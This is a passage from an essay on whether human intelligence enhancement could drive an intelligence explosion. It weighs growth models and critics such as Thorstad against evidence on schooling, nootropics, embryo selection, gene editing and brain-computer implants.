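Neither cycle is strictly an explosion, since both grow at a fixed rate. The 25-year cycle would accelerate if each round brought a larger gain. If ability were multiplied by 1.5 in the first round, then by 2, 2.5 and 3, its yearly growth would rise from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, and after a century people would be 22.5 times as able. Even then, each generation would notice only a slightly faster pace than their parents had known.

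### Why the choice of measure matters

Multiplying an IQ score, even by 1.1, isn't meaningful, so "ability" in these two cycles has to mean something like research output. The half-year cycle then ends with people producing 13,800 times as many useful results a year.

Even then, the shape of the curve depends on the scale. In the half-year cycle, the logarithm of research output climbs from 0 to about 4.1 over the fifty years, by the same small step in every round. People make the same discoveries on the same dates, but a graph of output shows exponential growth and a graph of its logarithm shows a straight line. A claim that intelligence will grow "exponentially" or "faster than exponentially" therefore means little until someone says what they are measuring.

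Ord finds that some claims about growth hold whether one measures a quantity or its logarithm. If the quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does so on the same date, so both scales show a singularity. Growth without a singularity, however, can be faster than exponential on one scale but not on the other.

The condition that λθ must exceed β also doesn't depend on the scale of the technology index, as long as β and θ are measured on the same one. If an economist squares the index, so that a doubling becomes a quadrupling, β and θ both halve and the comparison comes out the same. This is why the low β for chips, about 0.2, doesn't make an explosion easy. A 1 percent increase in the transistor count represents very little progress, so it also helps research very little.

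Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a proofreader goes from missing one error every hundred pages to missing none, the average number of pages between her mistakes becomes infinite, but the share of pages without a missed error rises only from 99 to 100 percent. She may be no better at writing books. Ord makes the same point about the average time a machine runs between failures. For an intelligence explosion, the measure has to track the ability to produce the next improvement, which an index of reliability or test performance may not do.

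### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines might reach roughly human intelligence, but argues against the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively. He means exponential or faster growth that continues until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Human enhancement could speed up progress for a century without producing anything close to that growth. But most of his objections apply to human intelligence too.

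Thorstad begins by arguing that growth of this kind would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. He is right about growth that keeps accelerating, which rarely lasts. World population growth accelerated for a long time and then slowed, and he cites it as a warning against extrapolating from such growth. But he also treats sustained exponential growth as extraordinary, and transistor counts grew 35 percent a year for more than four decades.

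Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so better researchers would face it too. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement.

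However, the researchers' gains compound over the same rounds. A β above zero doesn't rule out an explosion, because λθ might be larger. Thorstad acknowledges that several models predict an explosion even with β above zero. He is probably right about enhanced people anyway, since θ would have to exceed about 3. For AI, the answer depends on measurements of software research, and his examples from drugs and farming can't replace those.

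Thorstad also argues that any one bottleneck could slow the process and that physical limits would eventually stop it. Both points are true, but we can't infer from either how far an explosion could go first. By Amdahl's law, a process could become almost ten times faster even if nobody could speed up a tenth of it. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to what physics allows. He may well be right, but a living brain has much tighter limits than those set by physics.

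Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence and performance have grown much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear improvement.

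Ord doesn't mention Thorstad, but his discussion of chess undermines part of this evidence. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A player with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of winning, anywhere on the scale. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Progress in chess and Go is therefore linear or exponential depending on the scale.

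This doesn't fully answer the objection. Thorstad asks proponents to name a measure on which intelligence grows exponentially, and to explain why growth on that measure would make a system proportionately better at designing its successor. Better odds of winning at chess, for example, don't help with designing a successor.

Thorstad makes the same point against Chalmers, who offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that a fairly small advantage in ability over the average person let Alan Turing invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case, from a time when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing. He adds that many people alive then were cleverer than Turing but had nothing like his talent for designing machines.

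Chalmers's distinction between intelligence and design ability matters even more for enhancement. A treatment might raise IQ by 15 points and produce better lawyers, physicists and novelists, but the cycle continues only if it produces people who are better at enhancing brains. Chalmers replaces intelligence with self-improving ability, which for people would be skill at developing enhancements. Nobody has shown that this skill rises in proportion to anything a treatment could change.

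Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more vulnerable to Thorstad's criticism. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. He gets a singularity by assuming that a system contributes more effort as it gets smarter and that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He bases the second assumption on the claim that computer capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, so difficulty was rising.

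Thorstad can't rule out an explosion on this evidence either. He objects that Chalmers reasons from a single point on the curve relating ability to progress, but the figures for drugs and chips also cover only part of that curve. Ord shows that unless we know the curve's general form, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity. Such returns are still evidence, and nearly all the evidence on human enhancement points against a singularity.

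In his reply to an earlier group of critics, Chalmers suggested that speed and numbers might be enough even if the gains in intelligence shrink. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if it had no single thought that a human genius couldn't have. This is a good argument for software, which people can copy and run on faster computers. But enhanced people would still think with neurons, and each new one would take about twenty years to raise.

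## Raising intelligence through biology

Keeping people in school longer is the best-tested way to raise IQ scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of schooling adds 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the study design, with an average of 3.4. Some of the studies looked at reforms that made a whole age group stay in school longer, so the gain can't simply come from clever children choosing to stay.

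However, most researchers have already spent about twenty years in education, and another year in class would take a year away from research. The gains from schooling may also be narrow. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) found signs that schooling improves particular skills rather than general ability, and Flynn concluded something similar about the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

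The best-known "smart drugs" do little for healthy people. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of single doses and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin), which is prescribed for attention disorders, improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, by 0.12. Amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, but the tests mostly measured memory and attention, not intelligence.

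Research is more like a hard puzzle than a test of attention. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) asked 40 healthy adults to choose the most valuable set of items they could pack in a bag without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs, people tried harder and took longer, but their moves were less productive. Those who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

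A trial with 39 chess players gave a slightly more hopeful result. Franke and colleagues (2017) found that players on modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine thought longer about their moves and lost more games on time. Across all games, the drugs made no difference to scores. When games lost on time were excluded, players scored higher on modafinil or methylphenidate than on a placebo. Scientists rarely work under such strict time limits, so the drugs might help them a little.

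Supplements have a similar record. *SRG 4*, a set of notes from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not have been surprised if creatine gave normal people 3 extra IQ points. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) gave 123 people creatine and a placebo, each for six weeks, and found an effect so small that it may have been zero. Iodine can raise IQ by several points in places where people's diets lack it, but it does nothing for people who already get enough.

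Brain stimulation usually means passing a weak electric current through the scalp. Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of direct current in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined, although other researchers disputed how they had grouped the studies. Grover and colleagues (2022) gave people aged 65 to 88 alternating current for four days, and the participants' memory for lists of words was still better a month later. The treatment may have partly repaired ageing brains, and nobody has shown that it makes a healthy 40-year-old scientist better at science.

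Pearce points out that drugs are short-acting and that their benefits, if any, don't accumulate. For an explosion, this matters more than how small the benefits are. Someone who takes modafinil every day for ten years does not get smarter each year. Further improvement would have to come from better drugs, and three extra IQ points would hardly help a chemist find them.

### Choosing among embryos

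Inherited differences are more promising, because each generation can start from where the last one finished. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence. The procedure has five steps:

1. The woman takes hormones that make several eggs ripen at once. Doctors collect the eggs, and embryologists fertilise them in a dish.
2. After five or six days, an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo and freezes the embryo.
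3. A laboratory reads the DNA in these cells.
4. A program computes a polygenic score for each embryo. It adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, using estimates from studies of hundreds of thousands of adults.
5. The parents choose an embryo, usually one with a high score, and doctors transfer it to the womb. If the pregnancy fails, they try the next one.

The average gain in IQ over a randomly chosen embryo is

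gain = e(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here e(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a normal curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains among unrelated people. The formula halves R² because siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so their scores have half the variance of strangers' scores. The 15 converts the result to IQ points.

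Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a polygenic score that explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ, gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

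Embryo selection has diminishing returns to both better genetic scores and more embryos. A score has to explain four times as much of the variance in intelligence to double the gain, and choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles it.

The last column closely matches the best-known estimates, which come from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). The paper's table gives 4.2 points for the better of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten, 18.8 for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand. These estimates assume a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper, calls this conservative because real siblings differ by more. But a program has to predict this spread from DNA, which by the formula would take a score that explains half the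 variance in IQ. The best scores of 2014 explained a few percent at most.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing polygenic score for intelligence, which explained 4.3 percent of the variance. They randomly paired the genomes of young Greek men whose intelligence had been tested and simulated the embryos each pair might produce. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5. These gains are smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points almost entirely because the score was less accurate.

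Results for any one family would also vary widely around the average gain. In an example with a better score that explained 15 percent of the variance, Karavani and colleagues calculated that the chosen child of average parents would have an expected IQ of about 106, but could easily have one anywhere from 88 to 125. About one such child in four would be below the population average. This variation is a good reason for parents to hesitate, but it matters less to the argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends on the average over millions of children.

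### The newest scores

Scores have improved a lot since 2019, but it is hard to measure how much, because a score that predicts IQ well among strangers may predict it less well among siblings. Suppose parents with variants that help at school also tend to own more books. Among strangers, a child's score then predicts IQ partly because it predicts how many books are in the child's home. A couple's embryos would all grow up with the same books, so that part of the prediction can't help the couple choose between them. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* adds that ancestry and the tendency of similar people to have children together can also inflate predictions among strangers. If the link between score and IQ is 30 percent weaker among siblings, the 5-point gain in the example falls to 3.6.

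Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, writes that polygenic scores can explain up to 18 percent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, but that most studies compare unrelated people. Researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo testing, therefore tested their score on 4,642 pairs of siblings. Their preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, also reports that the score explained 16.4 percent of the variance in a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A follow-up, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), argues that most of the prediction reflects direct effects of the child's own genes. After correcting for errors in the short tests, it puts the association among siblings at about 0.45, or roughly 20 percent of the variance. In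 African Americans, the score kept 66 percent of its effect, so the same embryo selection would gain them only about two thirds as much.

Herasight's competitor Nucleus Genomics made the boldest claim in September 2026, when its founder said that a new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). That is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who didn't test would get an average embryo, not the lowest, so the expected gain from testing is about 7 points with ten embryos, or about 5 with five.

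Those figures fit the formula. Nucleus says that its score explains about 19 percent of the variance in underlying ability among siblings, which gives 7.1 points with ten embryos. But the 19 percent depends on a correction for the unreliability of the test, which in the UK Biobank has 13 questions and a two-minute limit. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability more than a test score, but it makes the result sensitive to the company's estimate of how unreliable the test is.

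In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev gives a reason to doubt that scores can get much better. When he wrote, before the newest scores came out, the best one explained 4.9 percent of the variance among siblings. A large study of siblings suggested that even a perfect score based on common variants would explain 14 percent, which would give a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. The 19 percent that Nucleus claims can't be compared directly with this ceiling, because the two numbers are measured differently. If the tests behind Gusev's 14 percent had a reliability of 0.6, the ceiling for underlying ability would be about 23 percent, and the best possible gain from ten embryos would be about 8 points. In that case, the companies would already be close to the limit for common variants.

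In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Freedom Bunker reports that the company said it would appeal. Choosing embryos by score could still raise intelligence on average, even if the score often fails to identify the smartest one. Karavani's team also tested a height score, about as accurate as Nucleus claims its IQ score is, on 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that in five families this child was shorter than the family average.

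Assuming ten embryos is also optimistic. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026), which draws on The Economist, reports that many couples get only two or three viable embryos per cycle. With three, selection using the newest score would gain about 4 points. Some embryos don't survive thawing and others don't implant, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. Branwen modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using records from two groups of IVF patients. Selection that should have gained 3 points from ten embryos gained only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the same losses applied to the claimed 7-point gain, it would shrink to between 1 and 2 points, though young and fertile couples would do better.

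Only 2.8 percent of American babies are born through IVF. Even if each of them gained 5 IQ points, the average for all American newborns would rise by 0.14 points, about as much as the Flynn effect used to add in six months.

Suppose instead that every couple in the world used IVF and gained 7 points per child. By the rough conversion from Olympiad scores, 7 points would raise research output by about 13 percent. Spread over the 25 years it takes to raise a researcher, the gain is half a percent a year. To keep technology growing at its historical rate with a fixed number of researchers, output per researcher would have to rise by about 5.3 percent a year, more than ten times as fast.

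Smarter geneticists could not close that gap by improving the method. Even with a score that predicted every inherited difference in IQ, and at the highest estimates of heritability, selecting from ten embryos would gain about 15 points, only twice the current claim. Selecting again in each generation would keep adding points for a while, since enhanced parents pass on their variants. But each round would take 25 years and add a similar gain, without making the next round faster.

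### Several generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection would avoid most of the waiting. Shulman first described it in its present form in 2009. A laboratory would select the best embryos from a group, extract stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and cross these to make new embryos. It would then repeat the cycle, and only embryos from the last round would become children. Shulman and Bostrom expected the eggs and sperm to take six months or less to mature, so ten generations would take about five years.

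Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. According to the abstract reproduced by MIRI, they expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years, but thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could make "very large changes" possible.

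Chicken breeding shows that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains of chicken on the same feed, two that breeders had left unchanged since 1957 and 1978 and a commercial one from 2005. At eight weeks, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 birds. Breeders achieved this without knowing which genes they were changing. Rapid growth also brought leg and heart problems, but breeders could see these in each generation and select against them. With iterated embryo selection, there would be no living person to examine until the last round.

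The predictions would also become less accurate with each round. Most variants in a polygenic score don't affect the brain, but they sit close on a chromosome to variants that do, and people usually inherit the two together. Every time a cell makes an egg or sperm, it shuffles its chromosomes and separates some of these neighboring variants. After several rounds, the laboratory may be selecting markers that are no longer linked to intelligence. It would also have used up much of the genetic variation it started with. A larger pool of donors would help and would reduce inbreeding, but Shulman and Bostrom note that the children would then be less closely related to the people raising them.

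The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs from stem cells in 2016 and got healthy pups, though only a few percent of the embryos survived. In 2024, a group led by Mitinori Saitou in Kyoto grew huge numbers of the precursors of human eggs and sperm. These cells must still go through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes, and the group could not get them to do so.

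In September 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon tried another way to make eggs. They put the nucleus of a human skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then made it discard half its chromosomes. They made and fertilised 82 such eggs. About 9 percent developed for six days, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes. Even if perfected, the method would be more useful to infertile couples than for iterated selection, because each new egg uses up a donated one.

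Iterated selection is still a proposal in 2026. Different versions of the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Iterated embryo selection* have forecast the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm for 2033 and 2036. Achieving one birth would be much easier than reliably producing ten generations in a row. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the cost of the first such embryos at $1 million to $100 million.

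Iterated selection, if it worked, would be the biological method most likely to produce people beyond the present human range. By the Olympiad conversion, a gain of 60 points would roughly triple research output, although nobody knows whether the conversion holds for a gain that large. But most of the gain would come at once, because ten rounds of selection would exhaust most of the useful common variants and leave a second programme less to work with. Chalmers would answer that people so far beyond us could invent an entirely different method. That may be true, but they would have to reach adulthood before they could do so.

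### Editing many genes

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos as they are. According to *Embryo Editing*, one advantage is that a clinic could edit only the embryo it planned to implant. Another is that if that pregnancy failed, the next embryo could get much the same edits and much the same gain.

Raising IQ substantially by gene editing would take many edits, because thousands of variants influence intelligence and each common one changes IQ by a fraction of a point. Suppose we edit 100 variants, and each edit adds 0.2 points if the variant itself affects the brain. If all 100 do, the gain is 20 points. If only a quarter do, and the rest are markers like those in the polygenic scores, the gain is 5 points, about the same as from choosing among ten embryos with a moderately good score. If each edit also has a 0.5 percent chance of damaging something else,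 100 edits have about a 39 percent chance of doing so at least once.

Scientists can already make many edits in animals. In 2023, the company eGenesis described pigs with 69 edits, intended to let surgeons transplant their kidneys into monkeys and eventually people. Its scientists edited cells in a dish, picked out cells in which the edits had worked, and cloned pigs from them. This solves the problem of errors, but doing the same in people would require human cloning. Most of the edits disabled copies of the same virus in the pig's genome, so one editing tool could make them all, whereas editing a hundred unrelated variants would require a hundred different targets.

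Doctors still edit human genes one at a time. The only known children with edited genomes come from an experiment by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first births in 2018. He had tried to disable a single gene to protect the children against HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Visscher and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, predict that editing many genes in embryos will become feasible within the next three decades. They mainly considered diseases, for which a few variants with large effects can make a big difference. Intelligence has hardly any common variants of that kind.

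### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Pearce thinks biology alone could produce a self-reinforcing cycle, but only if adults edit themselves. He accepts that changing embryos would be too slow for what he calls a "Biosingularity".

A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines, so that an "ultraintelligent person" could produce even better people. Another commenter replied that a wasp might be far more intelligent than every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer.

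Pearce expects these biohackers to use AI to simulate an edit, adjust it and simulate it again. Most would rely on user-friendly software rather than master genetics themselves. He also thinks they would enlarge their brains by growing new neurons, and reshape their skulls to make room. But complications mount quickly. In his own example, someone who copied the change in Tsien's mice might need a variant of another gene to dull the extra pain, and would then have to find out what that variant does. With 100 edits, 4,950 pairs might interact.

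There is some evidence that editing genes in an adult brain could work. Tsien's group designed the extra gene to be active mainly in the forebrain and mostly after birth, so the mice's better learning did not come from changes to their brains in the womb. In 2007, Adrian Bird's group switched a silenced gene back on in adult mice with a version of Rett syndrome, a severe brain disorder, and many of the symptoms disappeared. But many of the variants linked to intelligence seem to act while the brain is forming, so editing them in an adult may have little effect.

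Delivery is another problem. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons behind a barrier that keeps most large molecules out. Doctors can get genes into the brain with harmless viruses, but the immune system learns to recognise the virus and may block a second dose. This is a smaller problem for a patient who needs one treatment than for someone who plans to edit herself every few years, because it could end the cycle after the first round. Fatty particles partly avoid this problem. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used them to give a baby, KJ Muldoon, three doses of an editor designed for his own mutation. But these particles mostly end up in the liver, where his disease was, rather than in the brain.

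Pearce admits that proper trials of genetic enhancement would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject them. He proposes that people experiment on themselves without permission. That would save time only if they could tell which edits had worked. Gusev notes that the same person's IQ score differs by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart. To detect an edit that adds one point, researchers would have to test about 400 people before and after it, and more if they also wanted a control group. A lone biohacker would therefore learn almost nothing from her own score. An AI that simulated the effects of edits for her would need data from people who had already had such edits.

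Editing adults would shorten each round because there would be no wait for children to grow up, though there would still be a wait for trials. Shorter rounds would also need to add less intelligence. By the same rough conversion, and with a fixed number of researchers, 25-year rounds would each have to add about 75 IQ points to keep progress from slowing down, ten-year rounds about 30, and two-year rounds about 6.

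A gain of six IQ points every two years would add up to 60 points in twenty years. The technology has not yet raised anyone's IQ by even one point, and the trials would be too short to show whether the previous round had done any harm.

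## Joining brains to computers and copying minds into software

Gene editing is slow partly because every improvement has to be made in living tissue. Connecting a brain to a computer might avoid this delay. Engineers could upgrade the computer's processor or software every year, and the person would benefit without another operation or a wait for a new generation to grow up. Merging with machines therefore looks more likely to produce a runaway cycle than any genetic method, provided that a better computer makes the person and computer together better at research.

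### What the proponents expect

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that does most abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. He argues that language and science followed when our ancestors evolved more neocortex, and that an artificial extension would continue this growth without being limited by the size of the skull. He expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029, and the merger of brains and computers to have expanded human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

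In September 2026 Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up that wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to read and stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil called smartphones a barrier that slows our access to AI and wants to merge them with the brain. Subsense has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice. The cap it showed was a non-working mock-up, so Kurzweil's date of the 2030s looks very optimistic for this method.

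One of Elon Musk's main reasons for co-founding the implant company Neuralink in 2016 was to keep pace with AI. He argues that people with phones are already part machine but can send information only as fast as their thumbs move. A computer can send more in a second than a person can type in a year, so people without a faster connection would fall behind. In October 2026 he promised that within a few years Neuralink's users would send information much faster than anyone can speak or type, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

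Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that merging with machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for once machines surpassed them. He said most guesses about the date fell between 2025 and 2075. In January 2026 he and several co-founders launched Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Inc. Russia reports that the company aims to interact with billions of neurons to restore lost abilities and extend normal ones.

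Merge Labs plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Ultrasound can measure blood flow because it bounces off moving red blood cells. Blood flow in the brain follows the activity of neurons with a delay of a second or more, so it would be a slow signal if used alone. By October 2026 the company had not said what its device would be for, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

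### How an implant reads and writes

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse. Neuralink's implant turns these pulses into commands in four steps:

1. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews 64 fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement.
2. Each electrode picks up pulses from the neurons next to it, and a chip counts them many times a second.
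3. The patient tries to move a hand, and a computer records which patterns of pulses go with which attempts.
4. A program called a decoder, trained on these examples, turns new patterns into cursor movements or letters.

Speech implants work in much the same way, except that the patient tries to move the lips, tongue and jaw. A language model then picks the most likely words. The decoder recognises attempted movements, so it can't pick up a half-formed idea about chemistry.

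The signals also drift from day to day. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that Neuralink's users had to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating until the company trained a more stable decoder on 50,000 hours of recordings. Some now need only ten minutes. Electrodes can also fail. Most of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of his brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 10 to 15 percent of his electrodes still worked, compared with 39 percent of the next patient's. The company says it has since fixed the problem.

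An electrode writes into the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. More than a million people hear with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve at about twenty points. In a 2025 trial, a chip with 378 pixels under the retina let most patients who completed the trial read more letters on an eye chart. Both devices supply signals that a healthy ear or eye would send, and the brain interprets them as usual.

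Nobody knows how to write a theorem into a person's brain. The memory of a theorem is spread over connections among huge numbers of neurons, probably in a different pattern in every person, and one electrode makes many neurons fire at once. Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closest in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. In epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, they recorded the patterns that went with successful remembering, then stimulated the same neurons in similar patterns. Scores on a short-term memory test rose by about 35 percent. The stimulation helped patients remember pictures they had just seen, but it didn't give them knowledge they had never learned.

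### What implants can do so far

Infobae reports that only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain-computer interface in trials. Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 by January 2026, according to Reuters. By November 2026 it had more than 30, and American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage test a company normally needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

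The table gives the best speeds that Neuralink and several university teams have reported. Neuralink's typing figure and the range for healthy mouse users come from Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own posts. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports the result from BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals.

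| Team | Task | Best reported result | Typical healthy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Moving a cursor | 11.32 bits a second | 8 to 10 with a mouse |
| Neuralink | Typing with imagined fingers | 40 words a minute | about 40 to 50 |
| BrainGate | Typing with attempted finger movements | 22 words a minute, 1.6% wrong | about 40 to 50 |
| Neuralink | Attempted speech | 75 words a minute, 5.8% wrong | about 150 |
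| University of California, San Francisco | Attempted speech | 78 words a minute, about 25% wrong | about 150 |
| Stanford | Attempted speech | 62 words a minute, 23.8% wrong | about 150 |

Neuralink's speech result comes from one patient in his first week. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, notes that the company has not published a full paper on it or said whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak. 江流川 is more impressed by a patient at the University of California, Davis, who used a speech implant at home for 19 months to produce over 180,000 sentences.

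All of these results restore a lost function, and only the cursor record might also count as raising an ability above normal, since Neuralink says it beats most able-bodied people. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one square out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. On a grid of that size, 11.32 bits a second means clicking slightly more than one correct square a second. Chip.pl warns that laboratories calculate this rate in different ways, and nobody has independently checked the comparison with healthy people. Even if the comparison is accurate, the implant has made someone slightly faster at pointing, and pointing speed does not limit research in chemistry.

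A rival company, Paradromics, claims a far higher rate in *Think Fast*, over 200 bits a second. It tested its device on sheep by playing them sounds and working out from their brain signals which sounds they had heard. This measures how much the electrodes can read. The sheep weren't trying to say anything, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a person could send a message.

### Ten bits a second

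A person may not have much more information to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second. A very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for expert video-game players and for people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The eyes take in about a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

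By the same count, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits a second, so the implants are already close to the proposed limit. Zheng and Meister say that Musk could use a telephone just as well as an implant. If that limit is real, better electrodes would bring paralysed people up to the speed of a good typist but do very little for anyone who can already type.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that sending more data into the brain through an implant would not help anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too. He notes that the retina can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them.

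In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out what the brain does without our noticing, such as the constant corrections that keep us from falling over. They are right about the brain as a whole, but research is mostly deliberate thought. Their objection would help the case for merging only if an implant could extract something useful that its owner can't report. In a modest example from experiments in the 2000s, people watched about ten photographs a second while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, and a computer could often tell which photographs had caught their attention before they could press a button.

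The figure of 10 bits a second is also a rough estimate. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé and colleagues (2019) found that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits a second, and reading is in the same range. Even if the limit is several times higher, it would leave no room for the enormous gains that Musk expects.

A better reply is that everyone in these studies was using fingers, a tongue or eyes, and a brain that grew up with a new channel might learn to communicate faster through it. Researchers can test this. If implant users can one day send 100 bits a second of their own thoughts, rather than clicks on squares a computer chose, the objection is wrong. The best cursor rate in a 2017 Stanford study was 3.7 bits a second, and Neuralink's record is now about three times that. So far the records have reached about the level of healthy people, which fits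 both views.

### A perfect link to a library

Suppose a chemist's brain is linked to a library so well that she can recall any fact in it at once, as if she had always known it. Her colleague reads fast and has the same library on a screen, with a good search engine. What can she do that he can't?

A person who could look things up through a brain-computer interface would save time over someone using a screen. If the screen user looks up a hundred things a day at 20 seconds each, he spends 33 minutes on it. Saving that time in an eight-hour day would make the person with the interface about 7 percent more productive. She would also keep her train of thought, which could be worth more than the half hour. People can hold only about four things in mind at once, and the screen user may lose one of them every time he turns to the screen.

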